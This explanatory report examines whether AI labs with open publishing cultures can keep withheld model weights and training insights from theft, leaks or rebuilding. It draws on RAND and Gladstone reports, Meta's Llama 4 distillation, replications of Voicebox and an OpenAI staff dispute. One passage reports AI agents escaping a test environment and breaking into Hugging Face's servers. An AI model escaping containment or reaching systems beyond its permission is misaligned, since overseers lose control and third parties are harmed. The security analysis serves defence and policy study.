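# Whether a publish-by-default research culture can keep a withheld model secure

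## What is being withheld, and why might an open culture endanger it?

Once trained, an AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a set of files full of numbers. RAND, a US policy research organisation, describes these numbers, called weights, as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training adjusts them over weeks or months, using a great deal of computing power, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can then run the model, or train it further to change how it behaves, without repeating the original training or asking the developer.

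An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, says such models bring less wealthy groups into AI research, reduce a few large developers' control of the market, and let people use a model without sharing their data. It also warns of deliberate misuse and weak accountability. A withheld model is one whose weights the developer has decided not to release. The public may still be able to use it by sending questions to the developer's servers, which return answers while the weights stay there. Some developers do both. In August 2026 Meta gave its small Muse Glimmer model an open licence while offering developers access to the stronger Muse Spark 1.2, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).

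Machine learning took its publishing habits from universities, where a researcher's standing depends on papers. In a publish-by-default culture, researchers publish a result unless someone gives a reason to withhold it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and competitors built on it freely. Organisations with such a culture often also have wide internal access to code and models, joint projects with academics, and staff who move easily between employers. The worry is that an organisation with these habits cannot keep a model secure just by deciding not to release it.

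### What a developer may hold back

The most obvious thing a lab might withhold is a model larger or newer than the ones it offers for download. The lab's reason is often commercial, and it may need to keep the model secret only until the next release.

Developers also withhold unfinished versions of a model. During training, a developer saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, partly to recover from crashes and partly so that researchers can study how the model develops. Many copies of a model can therefore exist before anyone outside has heard of it, and every copy needs guarding.

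A developer may also keep a version of the model without safety training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Staff use this version to measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. A thief who wanted to do harm would prefer it to the public version. Its theft adds less risk if the finished model is open-weight, because anyone can download the finished weights and try to train the refusals away.

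Lastly, some developers train a version of a model to be good at something harmful, such as planning a cyberattack, to find out the worst that a malicious user could do with the weights. Few people need this version and it would never become sensible to release it, so the case for permanent secrecy is stronger here than for anything else on the list.

### Four ways to lose a model

"Losing" a model can mean four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence at all for another.

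In a public leak, the weights appear openly without the developer's consent. This is the easiest loss to establish, because outsiders can download and run the files, and the developer can compare the weights with its own. A leak does not show who was responsible or how far the copies have spread. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a discussion of open-weight models, notes that people can spread a model and modified versions of it without the developer's knowledge. The same is true of leaked weights.

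Undetected theft is copying that the developer has not noticed, or has noticed and not disclosed. A foreign intelligence service has good reason to keep its use of a stolen model secret. Yet Edouard Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at one laboratory had no concern about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's own had appeared. That test would catch only a thief who released such a model. Better evidence would come from network records, an intelligence service, a prosecution or a defector. The files for a large model are big enough that copying them should leave a trace in records of outgoing traffic, if someone keeps and reads those records. If a developer keeps no such records, its failure to find a theft is not evidence that none occurred.

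The third loss is of algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines these as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding weights and raw data. They are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are small enough to pass on in a conversation. They are still valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Over twelve months that is a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, so a competitor who acquires a year's worth of such insights can do with one chip what used to take nearly three.

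Weights and insights are also useful to a thief in different ways. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without doing any research, but gets only one model. A stolen training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The two overlap, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

The loss of an insight is hard to prove because no file has to be transferred. A rival that uses the same technique may have read about it in a paper, hired someone who knew it, stolen a document or thought of it independently. Establishing which of these happened requires dated documents, messages or testimony.

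An outsider can also rebuild the model without stealing anything. Sytsma (2026) observes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that a capability usually gets cheaper to copy after a developer has shown it is possible, because chips improve, training methods need less computing power, and know-how spreads. One shortcut is distillation, which ABC News describes as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. For this, an outsider needs only the answers that the service gives its customers. A matching benchmark score is equally consistent with a rebuild and a theft, so showing that a model was rebuilt calls for the outsider's training records, spending and dates. For a developer that withheld its model for safety reasons, a rebuild may be as bad as theft, but server security could not have prevented it.

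### From habit to loss

Four habits are under suspicion, and each has its own supposed path to a loss.

- Staff expect to publish. They therefore write up, present and talk over their methods before anyone has asked whether a method bears on the withheld model. A competitor reads or hears about it, and builds something equivalent for less money. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted put conference presentations and casual conversation among the major risks to insights.
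- Many staff have access. More accounts and laptops can then reach the model, and an attacker has to trick, bribe or hack only one person to copy the files. An early statement of this comes from Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, who pointed out that the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 31 authors, and that every developer had a laptop and needed some access to the models.
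- Academics collaborate. Serious outside study of a model often needs the weights, or something close to them, so the developer hands them over. A copy now sits in an institution whose security the developer does not run. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a proposal to let outside auditors work on models inside physically secured rooms, starts from this bind: auditors who can only send questions do poor audits, and auditors who hold the weights may leak them.
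- People change jobs often. They leave with methods in their heads and occasionally with files, and the next employer benefits. The experts in the RAND study rated former employees as a feasible route to insights even for the weakest class of attacker, an amateur with a few days and a budget of up to $1,000.

Publishing and job changes mainly threaten to expose insights, which would make the model cheaper to rebuild. Wide access and outside collaboration can threaten the weights. A story about researchers gossiping over training methods at a party is therefore evidence about the security of insights, but little evidence about whether anyone could have stolen the weights. Wide access may not put the weights at risk, because permission to send a model questions, or even to train it, need not include permission to copy its weights to another machine.

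### Culture defeats controls

Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies, has made the most pessimistic case, in a report for the US State Department. Drawing on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the leading laboratories, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) argues that competition pushes laboratories to invest in capability at the expense of safety and security. According to a passage TIME quoted in March 2024, many of the laboratories' own technical staff privately thought the protections too weak to resist a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker, and attempts to steal models would probably succeed without government help, "if they have not already". The State Department told The Washington Times that the report was one of many sources it might consult. Google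 DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously.

A year later, the same firm went further in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), reporting that insiders said state actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their laboratory was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything in it. After another year and more than a hundred interviews, Harris and Harris judge it almost certain that the Chinese government has penetrated every frontier laboratory. They describe a deep cultural aversion to anything beyond token security, which they attribute to a preference for speed rather than a habit of publishing.

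Harris and Harris had unusual access, and people who fear for their jobs do not speak on the record. But they report the allegation of regular weight theft without naming a model, giving a date or explaining how the files left. None of the public cases they list to show that the insiders' fears were justified is a theft of weights. They cite hackers sending deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer who stole trade secrets, a Microsoft cryptographic key in the hands of Chinese hackers, intrusions into US broadband providers, and the theft of private training data. They also advise assuming that China already knows every algorithmic secret of the US laboratories, but they credit the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three techniques that together raised its computing efficiency more than tenfold, and which DeepSeek then published. A rival that can invent such techniques has less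 need to steal them, so its progress is weaker evidence of theft.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its widest audience. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking, and Harris and Harris report that he had written an internal memo criticising the company's security. He therefore had direct knowledge of the company but also a quarrel with it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, dates his book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, to 4 June 2024, and thought that its forecasts of imminent human-level AI rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny. The security argument, in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, does not depend entirely on those forecasts.

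Aschenbrenner distinguishes model weights from algorithmic secrets and thought the secrets were the greater concern in 2024. He thought stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not help China much, whereas methods then in development would go into every later model. Thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, although perhaps only dozens at each laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough. Secrets could leak through talk at San Francisco parties, screens visible through office windows, and recruiters with large offers. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed practically everyone on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them. If that is right, the paper's author list served as a recruitment list, a risk of publishing that is unrelated to the paper's technical content.

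Aschenbrenner did not think the situation hopeless. Staff at quantitative trading firms told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor their firm's whole advantage, yet those firms keep their secrets. He wanted a need-to-know rule, under which people see only what their own task requires, along with vetting and monitoring of the few who do need to know. As a historical example, he cites Leo Szilard, who in 1940 pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might serve in a chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper, then reluctantly agreed. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly, with no published figure to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner says this wrong path doomed the German effort, which is a strong claim to base on one measurement. The episode also fits his thesis less neatly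 than he suggests. Fermi's result was the sort of thing classed here as an insight, and pressure from one colleague was enough to keep it unpublished, even in one of the most open scientific communities in the world, where Niels Bohr had insisted that secrecy must never enter physics.

### Guarding the file is enough

A developer can lock model weights in one place, which is impossible with gossip. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build much of their report on that contrast. An earlier RAND framework sets out five levels of security for weights, and already at the second level it requires developers to keep them only on servers, never on laptops. This rule removes whole classes of attack. Under it, a researcher who takes a laptop to Starbucks, an example that Gladstone's founders gave The Washington Times, may expose plenty of ideas but not the model itself.

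The two kinds of asset also do not need equal protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an organisation might reasonably aim for level four for its weights, which should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and level two for its insights, which should stop most professional opportunists. Such an organisation could keep talking fairly freely about its methods while treating the weights file as a military secret. A co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about forty, said in the talk *Security* that the group aims to give US laboratories the option of level five within three years. Level five is the top level and is meant to have a plausible chance against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

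None of these people claims that culture is irrelevant. A withheld model is seldom locked away from everyone. RAND's framework for securing weights treats training, research, internal use, the public service and installation on a customer's own machines as separate environments, each needing protection. In the research environment, colleagues who are used to open access will ask for the model, and somebody has to refuse them. Ladish and Heim add that people are usually the weak point of an information system, and that security is not easy to add later. The second point matters especially for an organisation that built its computing systems for sharing and then decides to withhold something.

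### Determined thieves get in anyway

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drew a different conclusion from the same poor security. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because rival states are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies operate in a way that makes theft easy. He wrote that closing the models would leave the best ones with a few large companies and the rival states, while start-ups and universities went without. Pablo Chavez, formerly head of public policy at Google Cloud, compared the essay with one that OpenAI's Sam Altman published the same month in favour of tighter control, and found that the two visions compete in some places and complement each other in others.

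Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner largely agreed on the facts. Situational Awareness reports an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI from any private company if that were its top priority, even after a crash programme to protect them. Aschenbrenner concluded that the government must step in, while Zuckerberg concluded that companies may as well publish the weights.

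They disagree about how much partial success matters. The claim that thieves will succeed is about the strongest attackers. RAND's scale runs from an amateur with $1,000 to an operation with a thousand specialists, years to work and up to $1 billion. If only an operation at the top of that scale can steal a withheld model, the model is still out of the hands of criminals, terrorists and most governments, whereas release gives it to them all. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues more generally that the level of security matters even when a company cannot withstand the top state operations. Delay is useful too. Sytsma expects export controls and similar tools to achieve only temporary containment, and wants governments to use that time to build defences against the harms that a model might enable. On this view, the value of withholding depends largely on how people use the time.

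In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg no longer argues that theft makes withholding futile. He writes that competitors copy innovations within months but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He says that Meta will resume releasing some open-source models, which leaves room for keeping others. His main objection to withholding is now political. Because he is concerned with the balance of power, he thinks the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. This nearly reverses his 2024 argument that withholding would fail, since the new objection has force only to the extent that withholding works. The essay also proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished checkpoints for security work, which would put copies of the least finished and least public models in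 more hands.

### Telling culture apart from weak controls

If an organisation that publishes or releases most of its work loses a withheld model, that alone does not show that its open culture was to blame.

A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris of a flaw that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. He later learned of a second flaw, which the company's own security testers had found and logged. He believed this one would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. He said both flaws went unrepaired for months after staff raised them, and he never learned whether anyone fixed them. The account is anonymous and one-sided, and he did not claim that anyone had used the flaws.

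If somebody had stolen the model, replacing the staff with secretive people who never publish would not have removed the risk, because one dishonest or hacked employee could still have exploited the flaws. Repairing the flaws would have closed that route, even if the staff had kept all their habits. On this comparison, the technical failure caused the loss, not openness. Culture may still help explain why the repair took months. Blaming publishing would require evidence that managers left access wide because restricting it would have delayed papers, inconvenienced collaborators or gone against what colleagues expected of one another. A rush to ship products would also explain the delay.

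It therefore matters whether the person who took the model used a permission that the organisation had granted to make sharing easy, or a hole that nobody had meant to leave. If closed developers with similar controls lose models by the same routes, a habit of publishing probably contributes little to the losses. If an organisation steadily leaks methods for years but keeps its weights secure, its controls are protecting the weights despite its culture. These comparisons are hard to make because known losses are few and undetected thefts go uncounted. The undercount may also vary between organisations, since one that talks freely about its research may also talk more freely about its break-ins.

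## What does a habit of publishing give away?

An organisation that publishes the paper, the training code and perhaps a smaller version of a withheld model can give rivals much of what they need to build something close to it, without anyone breaking a rule. A member of staff who thinks the work should be public can also leak it, which is a security failure in the ordinary sense. Warnings about open research cultures often mix up these two risks, but they need different remedies, since a stricter publication rule may not stop a determined leaker.

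### A released model taught by an unreleased one

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In ordinary training, the model learns only from the token that followed. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) also learns to match the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) gave to all the alternatives. If the training text is "she poured the tea into a cup", ordinary training uses only "cup" as the answer after "a". The teacher's probabilities also show that "mug" was nearly as likely, "saucer" less likely and "carburettor" very unlikely, so the student learns more from the same sentence.

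Engineers call the teacher's probabilities soft targets and the token that really came next the hard target. The quantity that training tries to make small is, in its simplest form,

loss = w × (mismatch with the soft targets) + (1 − w) × (error on the hard target),

where w, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the student listens to the teacher.

*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 models, describes distillation from a teacher model that the public could not download. In April 2025 Meta released two models for download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which served as the teacher. All three activate only some of their parameters for each token. Maverick, the student, uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters, while Behemoth uses 288 billion of nearly two trillion, so Maverick does roughly a seventeenth of the computation per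 token.

Running a model of Behemoth's size over trillions of tokens just to collect its probabilities would take a great deal of computation. Meta used codistillation, in which the teaching happens during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. This spread the computation of the teacher's predictions across that stage and covered most of Maverick's training data. Meta ran Behemoth separately on new data added to the student's training. It also varied w, the balance between soft and hard targets, as training went on.

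Meta credits the method with substantial improvements in Maverick's quality but gives no scores for a Maverick trained without Behemoth, so nobody outside the company can say how much of Behemoth's ability was released with Maverick. But Behemoth's weights can't be recovered from Maverick's files, because Maverick has about a fifth as many parameters and very different sets of weights can produce similar probabilities.

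Whether this matters depends on why the developer withheld the teacher. If the reason was commercial, the company may have wanted to give away a better small model. If the teacher can do something dangerous, the student may have learned some of that ability, and the developer has to test for it before releasing the student. A developer distilling its own model also has an advantage over an outsider because it can use the teacher's full probabilities and as much computing time as it can afford, while an outsider usually has only a public service's answers to learn from.

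Behemoth is a poor example of a model withheld because of danger. In April 2025, Meta said it had not released the model because it was still training it. *The Llama 4 Herd*, an outside technical summary that borrows Meta's title, still listed Behemoth as a preview in January 2026, with Scout and Maverick as the open-weight releases. *llama 4*, a page of personal notes and a weak source, attributes Behemoth's disappearance to poor performance. That may be right, since a model can disappoint as a product and still be useful for training other models.

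### What Meta disclosed about Behemoth's training

Meta also published enough about how it trained Behemoth, the withheld model, for a competitor to estimate how much computation the training required and how long it took. Meta used 32,000 chips, each achieving 390 trillion arithmetic operations a second, and a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token, which for Behemoth gives 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion, or about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Together the chips performed 32,000 × 390 trillion, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁹, operations a second, so training would have taken about 4.2 million seconds, or 48 days without interruption. This estimate assumes that Behemoth went through the whole mixture once, which Meta does not state.

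Other details are closer to what this report calls algorithmic insights. After pre-training, developers usually train a model to imitate examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers the model produces by trial and error. Meta found it had to discard 95% of the example answers for Behemoth, against about half for the smaller models. It selected hard questions by having the model attempt each one several times, and dropped those on which every attempt earned the same reward, since the model learns nothing from comparing such attempts. A redesigned reinforcement learning system, which could assign different models to separate chips, made training about ten times as efficient as in previous generations.

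Reading this could save a rival some failed experiments, although an experienced team may have known much of it already. Meta also withheld the parts that would have made copying easiest. It named MetaP, a technique for setting learning rates and similar quantities reliably, without explaining how it works. It described what the new distillation loss does but did not print the formula, and it did not release the training data. This is some evidence that people with a strong habit of publishing can write freely about an unreleased model and still be selective, though Meta may have been protecting a commercial lead and not thinking about safety at all.

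### Rebuilding a voice model from its paper

The clearest measurements of what a paper gives away come from speech synthesis. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a model that can read any text aloud in a person's voice, working from a recording of that voice only a few seconds long. Meta published a paper on the method but withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse.

A year later, researchers at Microsoft wanted to compare a new system with Voicebox but had no copy, so they built their own version. They trained it on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, the same amount Meta had used (Eskimez, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *E2 TTS*). The recordings came from Librilight, a collection that Meta's researchers had released in 2020.

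Researchers score such systems mainly on word error rate and voice similarity. Word error rate is the percentage of words a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the artificial speech. To measure voice similarity, another program turns the original voice and the imitation into lists of numbers and calculates how closely they match, with 1 as a perfect match. Tests differ between papers, so the table gives each model's scores alongside those of real human recordings on the same test.

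| Model | Trained by | Word errors | Word errors, real speech | Voice similarity | Voice similarity, real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox, original | Meta | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.662 | 0.754 |
| Voicebox, rebuilt | Microsoft | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.658 | 0.695 |
| E2 TTS, original | Microsoft | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.675 | 0.695 |
| E2 TTS, rebuilt | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners | 2.95% | 2.23% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
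| F5-TTS | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners | 2.42% | 2.23% | 0.66 | 0.69 |

People who had the Voicebox paper but never had the weights built a close copy of the model. Its error rate was within 0.2 percentage points of the original's, and its similarity score almost matched. These gaps are approximate because the two models were tested on different sentences and probably with different speech recognisers. The original's error rate was slightly lower than that of real speech, while the copy's was slightly higher.

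Microsoft's E2 TTS reused the design of Voicebox's audio model but dropped several supporting parts, including the one that predicts how long each sound should last. Eskimez and colleagues asked native English speakers to compare artificial speech with real recordings on a scale from −3 to 3, where a negative score means that the real recording sounded more natural. Twelve listeners judged each of 39 samples per system. The researchers' rebuilt Voicebox scored −0.78, and E2 TTS, trained on a similar amount of audio, scored −0.14. The researchers had more reason to perfect their own system than their copy of a rival's, so the improvement may be overstated. Even so, publication had let outsiders both copy Voicebox and use its design as a working starting point for a new system.

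Microsoft in turn published the E2 TTS paper and its test set without releasing the weights. About four months later, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of Cambridge and a research institute of the carmaker Geely had rebuilt that model too. The team trained its version, described in *F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024), on about 95,000 hours of public English and Chinese speech, using eight Nvidia A100 chips for a little over a week. That is more than 1,344 chip-hours, or about $2,700 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

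This second copy was less faithful. Its speech resembled the target voice as closely as real recordings of the same speaker resembled one another, but the recogniser made noticeably more errors on it than on real speech, whereas Microsoft's original had matched real speech on this measure. Differences in training data may explain part of the gap. In early experiments with a smaller version in Mandarin, the recogniser got more than half the words wrong in 7% of the test sentences. Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the way the design entangled text and sound. They changed the design to produce F5-TTS, which led to fewer recognition errors but imitated voices slightly less well, and then released their code and weights publicly.

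Sixteen months after Meta decided that Voicebox was too risky to release, anyone could download a model that did much the same job. Publishing, most of it by other people, had undermined Meta's decision even though its security had not failed. The Shanghai team acknowledged that criminals might use such a model to fool voice identification and called for watermarks and detectors, but released it anyway. A developer can therefore keep a capability from the public by withholding a model only until someone else releases a similar one.

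It is harder to say how much of this was due to Meta's paper. It helped with small details. Chen and colleagues took settings from Voicebox, such as how often to hide the speech sample from the model during training, that can otherwise take days of trial and error to find. But other groups were already close. Eskimez and colleagues note that ByteDance's Seed-TTS, which appeared at about the same time, seemed to share many features with E2 TTS, though its developers had disclosed too little for a proper comparison. If two companies were arriving at similar designs within weeks of each other, a public equivalent might have come only months later, not years, had Meta not published.

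Seed-TTS also shows that outsiders could get the method from papers but not ByteDance's resources. On one English test, Seed-TTS and F5-TTS had nearly the same word error rate (1.73% and 1.83%), but Seed-TTS scored higher on voice similarity, at 0.79 against 0.67. Chen and colleagues point out that ByteDance had used a far larger model and several million hours of speech.

That matters for language models, because these speech models are much smaller. Each has around 335 million parameters, and Behemoth has about six thousand times as many. A university group can rent eight chips for a week, but not 32,000 for seven weeks. Outsiders did replicate GPT-2, a 2019 language model, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version. In 2022, at greater cost, Meta trained OPT-175B, which is the same size as GPT-3. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design but kept its weights. Meta's researchers judged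 the two models broadly comparable. They needed 992 chips and about two months, with at least 35 manual restarts because of failing hardware.

A paper can therefore be enough for a competitor that already has money, chips and skilled engineers. Secrecy about methods most hinders groups that have some of those resources but would waste them on failed approaches without published guidance. It mostly delays a large rival company, and it makes little difference to an amateur who could never afford the training run.

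### Three departures from OpenAI

A researcher who disagrees with a decision to withhold a model may have a motive to disclose it that an ordinary employee lacks. The worry is reasonable, because large laboratories employ some people who disagree with them about releasing models. A recent dispute at OpenAI looks at first like an example.

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and the programme manager Jasmine Wang, all of whom worked on safety. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said the three had broken its policies by handling information outside established procedures. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg they had given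 company details to an outside group that tests AI models, including some about how OpenAI builds its systems. If so, algorithmic insight left the company, though nobody has publicly accused the three of taking weights.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It invited METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to join the investigation and examine internal records of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

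The dismissed employees gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said he was told in conversation, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case was about an executive's email. She had been given access to it for recruiting work and later asked the IT department to remove that access. The department did not, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported the mistake within minutes, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that she, Korbak and Balesni published on 8 October.

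OpenAI disputes the picture these accounts give. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not disclosed the specific reasons, and its comments to Fortune did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). METR declined to comment to NPR.

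The public therefore does not know what information changed hands, who all the recipients were, or whether they had promised to keep it confidential. It also does not know why the three did whatever they did, though they say they were doing their jobs. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, but that concerns OpenAI's motives more than his own. None of the three argues in any published account that OpenAI's designs should be public. They also deny being the source of an article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, which raised concerns about how well people could monitor its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say the article undermined their work on getting companies to agree to limits on designs that are hard to monitor. Somebody evidently told a reporter about the technique, but that person's identity and motives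 are also unknown.

Even if OpenAI's version is right, this is a poor example of staff leaking research because they think it should be free. Talking to a safety evaluator about an investigation is very different from posting a design on the internet. OpenAI is also an awkward test of a publish-by-default culture, because it keeps its most capable models closed. When the three describe its open culture, they mainly mean the freedom to disagree internally and to consult outside experts.

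The dispute shows how hard it can be to tell authorised from unauthorised disclosure when staff talk to outsiders as part of their work. Korbak and colleagues say that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. OpenAI calls the policies clear. If the staff are right, someone could be dismissed in October for a conversation that was their duty in August. OpenAI's account would mean that clear rules did not stop three trusted people from breaking them repeatedly. Outsiders have not seen the policies or the messages, so they cannot tell which account is right. A written rule about who may tell an evaluator what would have been useful in either case, and the three asked for one in their letter.

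### Scientists who share for a living also withhold

The worry about leaks rests on the assumption that scientists who have spent their careers sharing results cannot bring themselves to withhold one. Academic genetics is a good test of this assumption because it has strong norms of openness and no security department to enforce secrecy. For *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics*, Eric Campbell and colleagues (2002) sent questionnaires to geneticists and other life scientists at the hundred US universities that received the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Of 2,893 eligible scientists, 1,849 (64%) replied.

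Among geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or further information about published work, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Only 12% of geneticists admitted refusing such a request themselves. The two figures are compatible because a modest number of people can refuse many others, though some may also have forgotten refusing. Colleagues refused about one request in ten. If someone makes six requests, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

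The geneticists who admitted withholding gave mostly mundane reasons. Of these, 80% said that producing the material took too much effort, 64% wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% wanted to protect their own. Twenty-eight percent of all geneticists said that refusals had left them unable to confirm published research. The scientists who withheld had published their claims but kept back material that others needed to check or build on them, much as Meta published the Voicebox paper but kept back the model's weights.

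People who publish for a living withhold things quite often, so the strong form of the premise is wrong. But the geneticists withheld their own material, largely to save trouble or to publish more later. For an AI researcher whose employer forbids a paper, withholding means losing credit instead of protecting it, and Campbell's survey doesn't show how people behave in that position.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked biologists finishing postdoctoral posts about their job offers, including the salary and whether the employer would let them publish. He compared different offers to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would distort a comparison across people. In his comparison, employers that allowed publication offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay than those that did not.

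The sample was a small group of biologists in the 1990s, so the percentage is not a reliable guide to today's AI salaries. Job offers also differ in ways that a survey misses. The result still suggests that many scientists value publishing enough to give up money for it, which implies that an employer can pay for silence. People who mind secrecy most can refuse a secretive job, and those who accept one know the terms.

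An organisation that has published by default and then begins to withhold lacks that advantage. It has probably recruited people who gave up some pay for the right to publish, and a new restriction takes away part of that right. Tighter publication rules may therefore cause more resentment there than at a firm that was always secretive. Compensation might help, as might letting staff publish everything unrelated to the withheld model. Without either, Stern's evidence suggests that staff would most likely look for another job, but he studied job choices and did not examine whether a disappointed scientist would steal files.

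No public case shows a researcher leaking a model's weights because an employer had refused permission to publish. This is limited reassurance, since companies and leakers seldom explain why a leak happened. But a researcher who wants credit for a discovery gains little from leaking weights anonymously, which brings no authorship and could end a career. Describing the method at a new employer that allows publication is safer for the researcher and doesn't require access to the weights.

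## Does broad internal access reach the weights?

Employees of AI laboratories use new models well before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. When it announced the model, Anthropic did not plan to sell it generally. If a developer withholds a model permanently, only its staff and a few partners ever use it. Some of them work with versions that lack safety training.

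A thief who tricks, bribes or hacks one of these employees gets whatever that person's account can reach. A few accounts may reach the weights, but in a well-run laboratory most would reach only the model's answers, a lot of code and several years of internal discussion.

### Using a model and copying it

An employee with the narrowest permission can only send the model questions, as a customer would. An engineer who wants to train the model further submits a job, a set of instructions telling a cluster of machines to load the weights, run the training and save the result. The engineer does not need to read the weights directly, but in many computing systems a job can open exactly the files its owner can, so permission to train a model includes permission to copy it. A developer can prevent this by letting an approved training program read the files and denying that access to personal accounts.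 The few administrators who run the storage system will usually still be able to copy the files or change the rules about who can.

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights found that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights. It pointed to copy-resistant interfaces, which let people work with a model without giving them the file. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. Such interfaces suit some research poorly. A scientist studying how a model stores a fact may want to examine millions of its internal numbers, and an interface that allows this also lets a thief collect them over time.

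Special hardware can narrow access further. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the processor, so even an administrator should not be able to read them while the model runs. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked what AI security most needs. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, but the recommendations they identify as good for its business are more about testing, auditing and standards than hardware. Because the ranking is a list of work to be done, it suggests that these protections are not yet common.

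Code and documents are harder than weights to share without letting people copy them. A programmer has to read code to change it, and normally copies the repository (the store that holds the code and its history) to a laptop or remote workspace. People write documents for colleagues to read. In practice, anyone allowed to use either can copy it.

### Most of OpenAI's code in one place

For years OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone at the company with access to it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Five people familiar with the company's practices described this to Reuters, whose investigation AsiaOne published in November as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting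 site GitHub and in the workplace chat program Slack. Some staff had begun to complain about security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and employees took their concerns to senior executives and the board.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all of its code, and contains neither the critical details of its models nor the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

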